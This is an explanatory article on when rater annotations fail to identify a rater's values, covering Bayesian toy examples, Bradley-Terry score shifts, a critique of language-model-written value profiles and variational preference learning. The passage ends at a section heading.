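# When several sets of values explain the same rater annotations: identifiability in preference and value modelling

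## What it means for ratings to identify a rater's values

Preference and value modelling is the part of machine learning that infers what people care about from judgments they record. These people are called raters, and their judgments are called annotations. An annotation can be a label such as "toxic", a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two chatbot answers. Developers use annotations to train content filters and to steer language models towards answers that people prefer. Besides predicting the next label, some developers want to infer the rater's value set, meaning the values that led to the annotations and the weight of each value. Annotations identify a value set when no other value set under consideration would produce the same annotations equally often. Many datasets don't meet this condition because several value sets would produce the same annotations equally often.

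According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), 79% of the alignment papers it surveyed neither define nor describe "values", while 90% treat values as measurable. Annotations can be used to measure a rater's values only if different values lead to different annotations, but different values can also lead to the same ones.

A rater's values enter a model as a latent variable, a quantity that the model uses but no dataset records. In many such models, an encoder guesses the rater's values from their past annotations, and a decoder predicts annotations from that guess and the item being judged. If training rewards only good predictions, it doesn't penalize a wrong guess that predicts the same labels as the correct one. This problem affects both the toy model below and encoders used in practice, such as the prompted language models in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*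 (2025).

### Two value sets and four comments

Suppose a rater labels four comments, marking two crude insults against a group as toxic and two polite, harmless comments as fine. Under value set A, the rater objects to comments that demean groups. Under value set B, the rater dislikes crude language. Raters sometimes make mistakes, so suppose that under either set the rater picks the label that fits their values with probability 0.9. The probability of the label "toxic" is then 0.9 for each crude insult and 0.1 for each polite comment under both sets.

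| Kind of comment | "Toxic" under A | "Toxic" under B |
|---|---|---|
| Crude insult against a group | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Polite, harmless remark | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Polite claim that demeans a group | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Crude remark that demeans nobody | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The probability of the rater's four labels, which statisticians call the likelihood, is 0.9⁴ = 0.656 under A and 0.656 under B. Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior, the probability that the model gives each value set before it sees the rater's annotations. With a prior of 0.7 for A,

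$$P(A \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.656}{0.7 \times 0.656 + 0.3 \times 0.656} = 0.7.$$

The likelihood cancels, so the posterior equals the prior. The same would happen after four thousand comments from the first two rows of the table, whatever labels the rater gave them. If a developer reads "70% likely to object to demeaning groups" off the finished model, that 70% is the prior probability.

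*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) states the general rule: once the part of the model that the data identify is known, the data do not revise the prior on the rest. The data can still shift beliefs about the rest indirectly if the prior links the two parts. Suppose the model must also learn how careful the rater is, and under its prior, four in five raters with value set A are 90% accurate, but only two in five with value set B are. If many consistent labels show that this rater is careful, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67, and more labels do not raise it further. The increase depends on the link between care and value set A, which is an assumption in the prior.

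Testing predictions on held-out ratings, which developers exclude from fitting, does not help distinguish A from B if those ratings come from the same two rows, because both predict nine in ten of them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for representing people who disagree, similarly argues that an inferred preference component can predict comparisons well without corresponding to any stable value or social group. It says developers who attach value labels to components should validate those labels with people.

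A single comment from the third row provides more evidence about the rater's values than all the others. With equal priors, if the rater marks a polite but demeaning claim as toxic, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, built this kind of separation into a study of real raters. They asked 641 people to judge 15 posts, five vulgar, five anti-Black and five in African American English, each chosen to have only one of these features. The raters also answered questionnaires about their attitudes. Offence at the vulgar posts correlated with traditionalism (0.252) and with the belief that there is one correct way to use English (0.106). Offence at the anti-Black posts correlated with the belief that hate speech does harm (0.451) and negatively with traditionalism (−0.206). If every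 anti-Black post had also been vulgar, the data would have mixed these patterns. The team ran a second study on 571 posts that could combine features, and did not analyse the vulgar posts separately there because of this confounding. Most of these correlations are modest, so real raters divide much less cleanly than A and B do. The researchers also measured attitudes with questionnaires and did not have to infer them from the labels.

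### Definitions

The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term "identifiability" in 1949. He imagined an investigator who knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply, and asked what the investigator still could not work out (Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*).

For raters, write $\mathcal{V}$ for the collection of value sets under consideration, and $P_v$ for the distribution of annotations that value set $v$ implies on the items in the dataset. Two value sets $v$ and $v'$ are observationally equivalent when $P_v = P_{v'}$, so that both give every possible pattern of annotations the same probability. If the true distribution is $P$, the identified set is

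$$I(P) = \{\, v \in \mathcal{V} : P_v = P \,\}.$$

It contains every value set that remains possible once the distribution of annotations is known exactly. Let $v_0$ be the value set that the rater really has. In notation close to that of *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), the possible outcomes are:

- $I(P) = \{v_0\}$: full identification, also called point identification.
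- $\{v_0\} \subsetneq I(P) \subsetneq \mathcal{V}$: partial identification. The data exclude some value sets but leave more than one.
- $I(P) = \mathcal{V}$: the data carry no identifying information.

Which outcome applies depends on the list of candidates as well as on the data. If the list contains only A and B, a rater who marks nine in ten crude insults as toxic could have either value set. If the list also includes a value set C, under which the rater minds nothing and calls every comment fine with probability 0.9, the same annotations rule out C. The identified set is still {A, B}, but identification is now partial because the data have excluded one candidate.

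A rater can also hold both values. Let $w$ be the share of comments that the rater judges by A's standard, judging the rest by B's. The chance of "toxic" for a crude insult is 0.9$w$ + 0.9(1 − $w$), which equals 0.9 for every $w$, so if the rater labels only crude insults, the identified set for $w$ is the whole interval from 0 to 1. For a polite, demeaning claim, the chance is 0.1 + 0.8$w$, so a rater who marks half of such claims as toxic over the long run has $w$ = 0.5.

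A quantity computed from the value set can be identifiable even when the value set is not. In the definition that Florens and Simoni use, a function $a(v)$ is identified if it takes the same value for any two observationally equivalent value sets. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) applies the same criterion to a different problem and notes that only the quantity in question must be unique, not every component of the model. The chance that the rater will mark the next crude insult as toxic is identifiable because it is 0.9 under both A and B, but the rater's reason for marking it as toxic is not identifiable.

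When a model discovers types of rater instead of starting from a list, the names of the types are arbitrary, so swapping "type 1" and "type 2" throughout the model changes none of its predictions. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, allow for this with a weaker definition, identifiability "up to label swapping", which requires that for almost all parameter values, the distribution of the observed data determines the parameters except for how the latent variable's labels are assigned.

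### The Bradley-Terry model and its free constant

Votes between two answers offer another, very common example. A reward model gives each answer a score meant to reflect how much people prefer it, and developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model. For a question $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$ with scores $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$, the model assumes

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

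Scores of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Adding a constant $c$ to every score leaves every predicted vote unchanged, because the constants cancel in the difference $(r(x,y)+c) - (r(x,y')+c)$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) therefore remark in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the scores are determined only up to a constant shift. The constant can even differ between questions, because each vote compares answers to the same question.

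A common way to choose among equivalent sets of scores is to require that the scores sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does. This is a convention, and the votes provide no evidence for it. The differences between scores are identifiable if chains of comparisons link all the answers. If no chain links two batches of answers, a different constant can be added to each batch's scores without changing how well they fit the votes.

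### Scarce data, non-identifiability and a wrong model

A developer who cannot tell A from B may just have too few ratings. After one "toxic" label on a polite, demeaning claim, the probability of A is 0.9, but the label may have been a mistake. A second such label raises the probability to 0.988, and a third to 0.999. More ratings of such claims help because A and B predict different labels for them. The evidence can still build up very slowly. If A gave "toxic" a probability of 0.51 on these claims and B gave it 0.49, the value set would remain identifiable. However, it would take roughly 2,700 labels to provide, on average, as much evidence as the first label did in the example above.

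If the dataset contains only crude insults and harmless remarks, the rater's values are not identifiable, however many comments it includes. Manski likewise distinguishes identification problems from statistical imprecision, which vanishes as the sample grows. An identification problem can be solved only with better data, which in this example means comments from the third or fourth row of the table.

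A separate problem arises when the model includes no value set that fits the rater. Suppose the rater objects to any mention of the group, friendly or hostile, and the two harmless remarks were about the weather. Neither A nor B describes this rater. Polite, demeaning claims mention the group, so the rater marks them as toxic, and after three of them the model gives A a probability of 0.999. More claims of that kind would make the model even more confident in the wrong answer. Polite compliments to the group would reveal the error, because A and B both predict "fine" while the rater keeps answering "toxic". The developer would then have to change the list of value sets, because no weighting of A and B will reproduce the labels.

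Pukdee and colleagues used synthetic votes to measure how a wrong model affects prediction error. They fitted Bradley-Terry scores to votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model, and then to votes they had altered so that no scores could reproduce them. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted chance of winning fell from 0.069 to 0.028 for the votes that followed the model, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 for the altered votes. In both cases, the fitted scores approached those of the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, so their convergence is not evidence that the model is right.

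Non-identifiability need not cause any prediction errors. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) makes this point about votes between answers, where the distribution of votes can be completely determined while several explanations of what produced it remain possible. A developer who looks only for bad predictions may find a wrong model but will miss a non-identifiable one.

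### When the ambiguity matters

Much ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for reward functions, which assign a number to each outcome. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, $g(R)$ whatever the developer wants to compute from it, and $R^*$ the true reward function. The data are sufficient for the purpose if, for every $R'$,

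$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*).$$

The condition requires every reward function that fits the data to lead to the same result. It holds despite the free constant in the Bradley-Terry model when $g$ picks the highest-scoring answer to a question. It fails if a chatbot is programmed to refuse whenever all the candidate answers score below zero, because a different constant would change which questions get a refusal. The same applies to the two value sets. A filter that receives only crude insults gives the same results with either set, but for polite, demeaning claims, A recommends removal and B recommends leaving the comment up.

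Better analysis of the same annotations cannot settle that disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues show that any test between two observationally equivalent models, A and B, is wrong at least half the time under one of them. The test depends only on the data, which have the same distribution under both models, so it picks A with the same probability $p$ whichever model is true. Its error probability is therefore $1 - p$ if A is true and $p$ if B is true, and at least one of these is one half or more.

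Ratings may not determine which of two notes is better. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) analyses a model in which raters score notes, and each note $j$ has a quality $q_j$ and an ideological position $v_j$. Replacing $q_j$ with $q_j + \gamma v_j$, for any number $\gamma$, leaves every rating unchanged if the raters' parameters are adjusted to compensate. If one note has quality 1 and position 0, and another has quality 0.5 and position 1, then setting $\gamma = 1$ changes their qualities to 1 and 1.5, which reverses their order. Choosing the better note to display therefore requires information that the ratings do not contain.

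One response is to let the prior decide. Florens and Simoni cite Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that non-identification causes no real difficulty for a Bayesian, since a proper prior always yields a well-defined posterior. That is true of the calculation, but it also means the output gives no sign that the ratings failed to identify the rater's values. Another response is to choose the simplest explanation. Manski objects that he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and argues that a decision-maker need not accept any single hypothesis.

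He recommends minimax regret, which selects the action whose worst shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Suppose leaving up a claim the rater finds toxic causes a loss of 3, and removing a claim the rater finds fine causes a loss of 1. Removing the claim then risks a regret of 1 and leaving it up risks a regret of 3, so the rule selects removal without deciding between A and B. If both mistakes cause a loss of 1, the regrets tie. A Bayesian with the 0.7 prior would still remove the claim, but would be relying on a number the rater never supplied.

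## Value profiles written by a language model

The developer in the toxicity example chose a prior of 0.7 for value set A, and the finished model returned that number. When a language model infers the values, nobody sets the prior directly or can read it off as a number. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues built such a system in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. One language model, the encoder, writes a value profile, which is a short plain-language description of the values the rater may hold. A second language model, the decoder, predicts the rater's labels from that profile.

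One profile from the toxicity data lists a high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity. Raters can read a profile like this and object to it, which would be hard to do with a list of numbers. But a profile can predict a rater's labels well and still describe values that the rater doesn't have.

### How the system works

The team tried three Google models as the encoder: Gemini 1.5 Pro and two smaller Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They kept the encoder's parameters frozen and prompted it to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the rater may have, general enough to apply to other situations. The decoder was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which the team fine-tuned to predict ratings.

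The team randomly split each rater's ratings into two parts. The encoder received the first part, and the decoder predicted the second. The split could fall anywhere that left at least two ratings in each part, so some profiles were based on very few ratings. The team also trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so in testing it used profiles of people whose ratings it had never seen. They repeated this with five random splits of the raters.

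| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Items | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US survey questions | 10,000 | 77 | 731,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether comments are toxic | 864 | 19,000 | 37,000 |
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 160 | 990 | 65,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether actions are moral | 4,500 | 31,000 | 199,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | UK political statements | 259 | 1,100 | 3,100 |
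| Prism | Which chatbot answer is better | 1,400 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Each "rater" in ValuePrism is a written value, right or duty with judgments attached, not a person, so the correct profile is known. Habermas-Likert and Prism are small, and the team considers their results noisy.

### How much a profile helps prediction

To compare profiles with other descriptions of a rater, the team measured usable information, which is the reduction in prediction error that a description makes possible. Let $X$ be the item, $Y$ the rating, $R$ the rater and $g(R)$ a description of the rater, such as a profile. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the family of available predictors, here the versions of the decoder that fine-tuning can reach. The lowest average error with the description is

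$$H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid X, g(R)) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(X, g(R))(Y)\big],$$

where $f(X, g(R))(Y)$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the actual rating. The usable information is the difference between the errors without and with the description:

$$I_{\mathcal{F}}(g(R) \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{F}}(Y \mid X, g(R)).$$

The team estimated the information in a description by fine-tuning one decoder with the description and one without, then taking the difference between their average errors on the test raters. On DICES, the error was 0.668 nats (the unit based on natural logarithms) without any information about the rater and 0.594 nats with a profile written by Gemini, so the profile supplied 0.074 nats. Giving the decoder up to 16 of the rater's actual ratings reduced the error to 0.563 nats, 0.105 nats lower than without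 any information about the rater. The profile therefore preserved about 71% of the information in those ratings.

Gemini's profiles preserved over 70% on all four large datasets. The next table also includes the smaller encoders and an experiment in which many raters share a few profiles. Negative numbers mean the decoder predicted worse with the profiles than without them.

| Information preserved | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B | Gemini | 2 shared profiles | 4 shared | 8 shared |
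|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 43% | 76% | 74% | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 18% | 33% | 76% | −5% | 37% | 46% |
| DICES | −14% | −36% | 71% | 60% | 88% | 93% |
| ValuePrism | 72% | 78% | 94% | 0% | 20% | 23% |

These percentages compare profiles with raw ratings, which leave much unexplained. On DICES, the profile removed only 11% of the original error and raised accuracy from 71.8% to 75.7%. The comparison also somewhat favours the profiles, because the encoder read all the ratings set aside for it, while the decoder in the comparison read at most 16 on DICES, where the average rater gave about 400. The share of information preserved may be lower than 71% when measured against everything the encoder read.

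*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests checking whether an inferred description predicts better than a few of the person's earlier answers would. By that standard, a Gemini profile predicted about as well as eight raw ratings on OpinionQA, four to eight on DICES and Hatespeech-Kumar, and 16 to 32 on ValuePrism.

To find shared profiles, the team sampled 100 profiles at random and had the decoder predict the ratings of every item under each one. A search then picked the set of two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest error when each rater was assigned the best-fitting profile in the set. The resulting groups predicted ratings better than the best single demographic grouping of similar size. On OpinionQA, one of the two groups consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of liberals, although the encoder had seen no demographic information.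 On DICES, the groups cut across every demographic category. The team suggests that raters on these two datasets may follow a few common patterns, while disagreement on ValuePrism is harder to sort into groups.

The team also tested whether the decoder uses profiles in a way that makes sense to a reader. For each item, they computed the decoder's predictions under 100 profiles and picked the two profiles whose predictions differed most. They then asked Gemini to match each profile to its prediction. In one example, the question was whether it is moral to decline a vaccine. One profile prioritised individual liberty and the other the collective good, and the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% under the liberty profile and 3% under the collective-good profile. Gemini matched profiles to predictions correctly 80% of the time on Prism and 90% to 96% of the time on the other five datasets,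 compared with 50% expected from guessing.

### What fills the gap when ratings do not decide

The paper warns that several underlying values could support the same ratings, and that without additional information the encoder "may arbitrarily assign a guess to the underlying values". Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), describes the method as inferring values that could have led to a person's judgments, which is a weaker claim than saying it infers the values that did.

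The probability that a language model writes a given profile depends on the ratings, the rest of the prompt and the model's training. If two profiles explain the ratings equally well, any difference in how often they appear comes from the model and the prompt. For example, the model may have read about people condemning slurs as harmful to groups more often than as bad manners, which could make it write the profile about harm more often.

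Suppose that, given the toxicity rater's four labels, the encoder writes "objects to comments that demean groups" (value set A) in 19 runs out of 20 and "dislikes crude language" (value set B) in the other. Among 100 raters who gave these labels but hold B, about 95 would receive a profile describing A. The 19-to-1 ratio acts like a prior of 0.95 for A, but a developer who runs the encoder once per rater would see only the profile, not the ratio.

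The encoder might also include both values, because the prompt includes the sentence "It is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive." But a list of beliefs reads as a description of someone who holds all of them, so such a profile describes a rater who minds both crude language and demeaning claims. A decoder that applies that profile literally will predict "toxic" for polite, demeaning claims and for crude remarks that demean nobody, and one of those predictions is wrong whether the rater holds A or B.

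The published profiles contain such lists. One DICES profile describes the rater as highly tolerant of offensive language, unaware of subtle toxicity and generally optimistic. Each of these traits could explain why a rater rarely chose "toxic". A tolerant rater notices the offence and accepts it, whereas an unaware rater misses it, so the two would respond differently if someone pointed it out.

Some profiles contain words such as "may" and "possibly", but these hedges are a poor guide to which statements the ratings support. In one Hatespeech-Kumar profile, the smallest encoder, given only toxicity labels, hedged the statement that the rater leans left politically but not the statement that the rater has a strong sense of social justice. In a profile of a British rater who favoured a carbon tax, the same encoder wrote that the rater might be socially liberal, adding, "Individuals who support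 environmental regulations may also hold other socially progressive views." This reason is a claim about people in general that may well be true on average, but this rater's answers are not the evidence for it.

The prompt can affect what the model writes when evidence is missing. In *Value Faces* (2026), a language model read people's conversations and scored them on ten values from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning that the person showed the opposite of the value. The researchers let the model answer "No data" for values that never came up. In pilot tests without that option, the model gave such values artificially low scores, wrongly indicating that the person opposed them. A profile-writing prompt in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) includes a heading for aspects of the user that lack evidence, conflict across samples or cannot be determined. A similar heading would make the gaps in Sorensen's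 profiles clearer, provided that the model can recognise when other explanations also fit the annotations.

### What the reported results show about the rater

The usable-information results show that profiles depend on the rater. If the team had shuffled the profiles among raters at random, most of the gain would have disappeared. But replacing a true profile with a false one that was equally predictive would not have reduced the gain. The held-out ratings were unlikely to distinguish two such profiles, because the team split each rater's ratings at random and the held-out ones therefore contained the same mix of items as those the encoder had read.

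On DICES, eight shared profiles preserved 93% of the information, while profiles written for each rater individually preserved 71%. The eight shared profiles were written from the ratings of at most eight of the 160 raters, so nearly every rater was assigned a profile written about someone else, and these profiles predicted the ratings better than the raters' own profiles did. The raters may share a few outlooks, as the team suggests. Another possible explanation is that the search checked every candidate profile against the rater's ratings and kept the best, whereas the encoder wrote a single profile that was not checked. In either case, a profile's predictive success is weak evidence that it captures what is particular to one person.

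The political split on OpinionQA is better evidence, since it links the profiles to something the raters reported separately. But we can't infer which values led a group's members to their answers just from knowing that the group is conservative. One person can oppose a welfare programme because they distrust government, and another because they think people should support themselves.

ValuePrism allows a more direct test because the true value is known. The decoder gained 0.358 nats from reading the true value, 0.286 from Gemini's profile, and 0.305 from up to 32 example judgments. The inferred profile was about 80% as informative as the true value, and the examples about 85%. Adding the inferred profile to the true value gained only another 0.003 nats. These figures still only compare how well the decoder predicts judgments. To find out how often the encoder identified the right value,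 one would have to compare its text with the value that produced the judgments, then check whether its mistakes were concentrated where another value fitted equally well.

The 80% to 96% accuracy in the matching test shows that changing the profile changes the decoder's predictions in the direction that the words suggest. Shuffling the profiles among raters would leave the score unchanged, because the test never uses the rater's own answers. The test also picks the two most different predictions for each item, which makes matching easier, and the judge is the same model that wrote the profiles.

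The team also found the decoder well calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. A decoder can be well calibrated even when the profiles are false. Suppose half the raters hold A and half hold B, and the encoder, given only crude insults and harmless remarks, writes profile A for all of them. If the training ratings include some polite, demeaning claims, raters with this profile will mark such claims as toxic half the time, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The decoder will learn to predict 0.5 and be perfectly calibrated, although the profile is wrong for half the raters.

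The problem would also barely show in the average error. A prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 nats per claim, while a decoder given the rater's true value set would average 0.325. If such claims make up 2% of the dataset, the difference adds only about 0.007 nats to the average loss per item.

Sorensen and colleagues propose that any error left after the decoder is given a profile be treated as irreducible randomness in people's ratings. In this example, more than half of the error on polite, demeaning claims would vanish if the developer knew which value set the rater held. Error also fell on ValuePrism, from 0.566 to 0.493, when the true value replaced Gemini's profile, so part of the supposedly irreducible error came from the profile.

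A final experiment used 100 sampled profiles to simulate a population of raters and predict which items people would agree on. Predicted agreement correlated positively with actual agreement on the three datasets that the team could test, but explained less than a fifth of its variation. This result, too, depends only on the collection of profiles as a whole, so it would be the same if each profile belonged to a different rater.

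### What freezing the encoder achieves

Sorensen and colleagues argue that freezing the encoder keeps the profiles meaningful. If they had trained the encoder and decoder together to minimise prediction error, the encoder might have learned to write "appreciates brevity" for every lenient rater, and the decoder to predict lenient ratings from that phrase. Predictions would have improved, but the text would have become misleading. A frozen encoder cannot learn such a code, so they expect profiles to predict ratings only through the values that the words describe.

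That argument is sound for the encoder's language, and the matching test supports it for the decoder, which was trained and could have drifted. But freezing the encoder only preserves the meaning of the sentence it writes, and has no bearing on whether it chose the right sentence for this rater. "Objects to comments that demean groups" and "dislikes crude language" are both ordinary English, and a reader would understand whichever one the encoder wrote.

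Freezing the encoder also preserves its biases. If it favours explanation A whenever A and B fit equally well, it will choose A for every such rater, and more ratings of the same kind won't correct this, even if the encoder is trained on them. The table of results shows how much depends on the choice of encoder. On DICES, Gemini's profiles improved predictions, while profiles that the Gemma models wrote from the same kind of data made them worse. On OpinionQA, Gemini and the larger Gemma model did almost equally well, at 74% and 76%. These scores don't show whether the two models attributed the same values to the same people, but comparing their profiles rater by rater would.

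### Testing for ambiguity by repeated sampling

A developer can look for rival explanations by having the encoder write many profiles for the same rater. The developer needs some of the rater's annotations that the encoder has not read, and a large pool of other items, which need no labels.

1. Sample many profiles from the same annotations, varying the random seed, the wording of the prompt and the encoder.
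2. For each profile $v$, compute $L(v)$, the decoder's total error on the rater's unread annotations. Keep the set $K$ of profiles whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the lowest. With a margin of 1 nat, the best profile makes these annotations at most 2.7 times as probable as any other profile in $K$ does.
3. For each item $x$ in the pool, compute the largest disagreement between the profiles that remain:

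$$D(x) = \max_{v, v' \in K} \big|\, p(\text{toxic} \mid x, v) - p(\text{toxic} \mid x, v') \,\big|.$$

Items with a large $D(x)$ are those on which the inferred values matter and the existing annotations do not settle them.

Suppose 20 samples for the toxicity rater yield 15 profiles describing A, three describing B and two describing C, a rater who objects to nothing. The unread annotations cover five crude insults and five harmless remarks, and the rater mistakenly called one of the insults fine. A and B each have an error of 3.25 nats and C has 9.84, so the developer can rule out C. A and B give identical predictions for crude insults and harmless remarks, but their predictions differ by 0.8 on polite, demeaning claims and on crude remarks that demean nobody, so the developer should show the rater comments of those two kinds next. The developer should not treat the 15-to-3 split as five-to-one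 odds in favour of A, because it reflects which profiles the encoder tends to write.

Sorensen's system already does much of this computation. The grouping experiment and the matching test both required predictions for many items under 100 profiles, and the matching test also searched for the profiles whose predictions differed most. But those profiles came from different raters, and the test for ambiguity needs several profiles of one rater that predict that rater's known annotations equally well.

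Finding disagreement is informative, but finding none proves little, because the encoder may never produce the rival explanation. If it writes B in only 1% of runs, 20 samples will miss B 82% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300 samples. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, give the general formula. If $M$ explanations fit the data and the model produces explanation $h$ with probability $p(h)$, then $N$ samples will on average cover the following share of them:

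$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{h} \Big(1 - \big(1 - p(h)\big)^{N}\Big).$$

Researchers tested language models on problems with a known, complete list of valid answers, such as working out which causal diagrams fit a set of experiments. The models often gave valid answers but repeated the same few, and they missed more of the others as the number of valid answers grew. The models dated from 2025 or earlier and the tasks did not involve values, but any model that strongly favours some explanations will rarely produce the others, so drawing more samples is an inefficient way to find them. A developer could instead request a profile that explains the ratings without mentioning, for example, harm to groups, then check whether it predicts the ratings as well as the other profiles do.

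Using several encoders matters for the same reason. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine openly available models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most likely answers stabilised quickly but often differed from those of other models. The choice of model affected results more than the wording of the prompt. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that judgments also depended on how the researchers asked the question. Neither study inferred profiles from a rater's annotations, so they show only that one model's consistency can hide disagreement between models.

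No study appears to have measured directly how much value profiles vary across samples, prompts and encoders. Sorensen and colleagues left for future work the question of how sensitive the profiles are to the choice and number of ratings. The closest evidence comes from *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), in which language models inferred personality from interviews with 518 people who had also completed a short questionnaire. Over three runs of one model, the scores for all five traits were highly repeatable, with reliability between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 means perfect agreement. Reliability was 1.00 for conscientiousness, but the main models' scores for that trait had a correlation of 0.25 at best with people's own reports. The interviews may have contained little evidence about personality, in which case the models were filling in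 the missing information the same way each time.

Values inferred from chats have matched people's own reports better. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model's value charts correlated at about 0.58 with charts from a survey. The model was at a disadvantage on values that had never come up in conversation, but this was hard to detect from internal consistency, which was about the same for the inferred charts (0.78) as for the survey charts (0.72).

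*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes repeating the same prompt from rewording it, and recommends repeated runs even at temperature 0, the setting that removes most deliberate randomness from a model's output. The first step of the test should include both repeated and reworded prompts. If a rater's labels leave A and B equally likely, a temperature of 0 would mostly hide the ambiguity, because the encoder would write the same guess each time.

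The test also depends on the decoder. A decoder that has learned to predict 0.5 for polite, demeaning claims under profile A will show less disagreement between the two profiles than their wording implies. Decoders in Sorensen's experiments were also less accurate and less well calibrated on datasets they had not been trained on. The items that best separate A from B may be of a kind that the dataset lacks, where the decoder's predictions are least trustworthy. People can compensate by reading the surviving profiles and writing comments that should get different ratings under each. Sorensen and colleagues propose choosing items for raters to label by how informative the labels would be about values.

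## User vectors that stop carrying information about the user

Sorensen and colleagues froze their encoder so that its profiles would keep their ordinary meaning. Variational preference learning instead trains the encoder and decoder together and describes each rater with a vector, a list of numbers with no ordinary meaning to preserve. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for raters who choose between two answers, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

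Developers usually fit a single reward model to everyone's votes. If half the raters prefer detailed answers and half prefer concise ones, this shared model scores both kinds about equally and suits neither group. If one group is larger, the scores reflect that group's preferences. To avoid this, a personalised model also receives a vector for each rater, so it can score the same answer differently for different people. But training can end with the encoder producing the same vector for every rater and the decoder ignoring it when scoring answers. This failure, called posterior collapse, turns the personalised model back into a shared one.

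### How the method works

A pretrained language model first converts each question and answer into numbers. The encoder reads a handful of one rater's votes in this form, up to eight in the main language experiments, and returns a mean and a variance for each coordinate of the vector. Training then draws a vector $z$ from that distribution. The decoder takes $z$ together with a new answer $y$ to a question $x$ and gives the answer a score $r(x,y,z)$. The Bradley-Terry model turns two such scores into the chance of a vote:

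$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the rater chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Write $D_h$ for the votes of rater $h$, $q(z \mid D_h)$ for the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ for the prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x, z)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

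The logarithm measures how well the decoder predicts the rater's votes from a vector drawn for that rater. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution for the rater lies from the prior, and is zero only when the two are identical. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this distance. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising each rater with a precise and arbitrary vector. It also keeps the vectors close to a known distribution, from which the developer can sample when training a system to serve many kinds of people.

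The free constant in Bradley-Terry scores can now vary with the rater as well as the question, so raw scores can't be compared between raters. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned scores also had very different scales for different user vectors. Before using the scores to train simulated robots, they replaced each score with the option's average predicted chance of beating a sample of alternatives, which always lies between 0 and 1.

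They tested the method on two language datasets with simulated raters. In Pets, every answer describes a bird, a dog, a cat or a rabbit. Both types of rater like birds best and rabbits least, but one type prefers dogs to cats and the other the reverse. The second dataset, UltraFeedback-P, uses existing chatbot answers with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each type of rater votes for whichever answer scores higher on one of these attributes. A two-type version uses helpfulness and honesty, and a four-type version uses all four.

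For the two-type version, the team kept only pairs on which the types disagree. When both types vote on the same pairs, a shared model is right at most half the time, because each correct prediction for one type is wrong for the other. With GPT-2 as the language model, the shared model scored 49.8% and variational preference learning scored 74.7%. With four types, the scores were 53.5% and 61.5%. The vectors therefore carried information about the raters. However, the team had set $\beta$ to 0 for UltraFeedback-P, which removed the penalty.

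### How the decoder comes to ignore the vector

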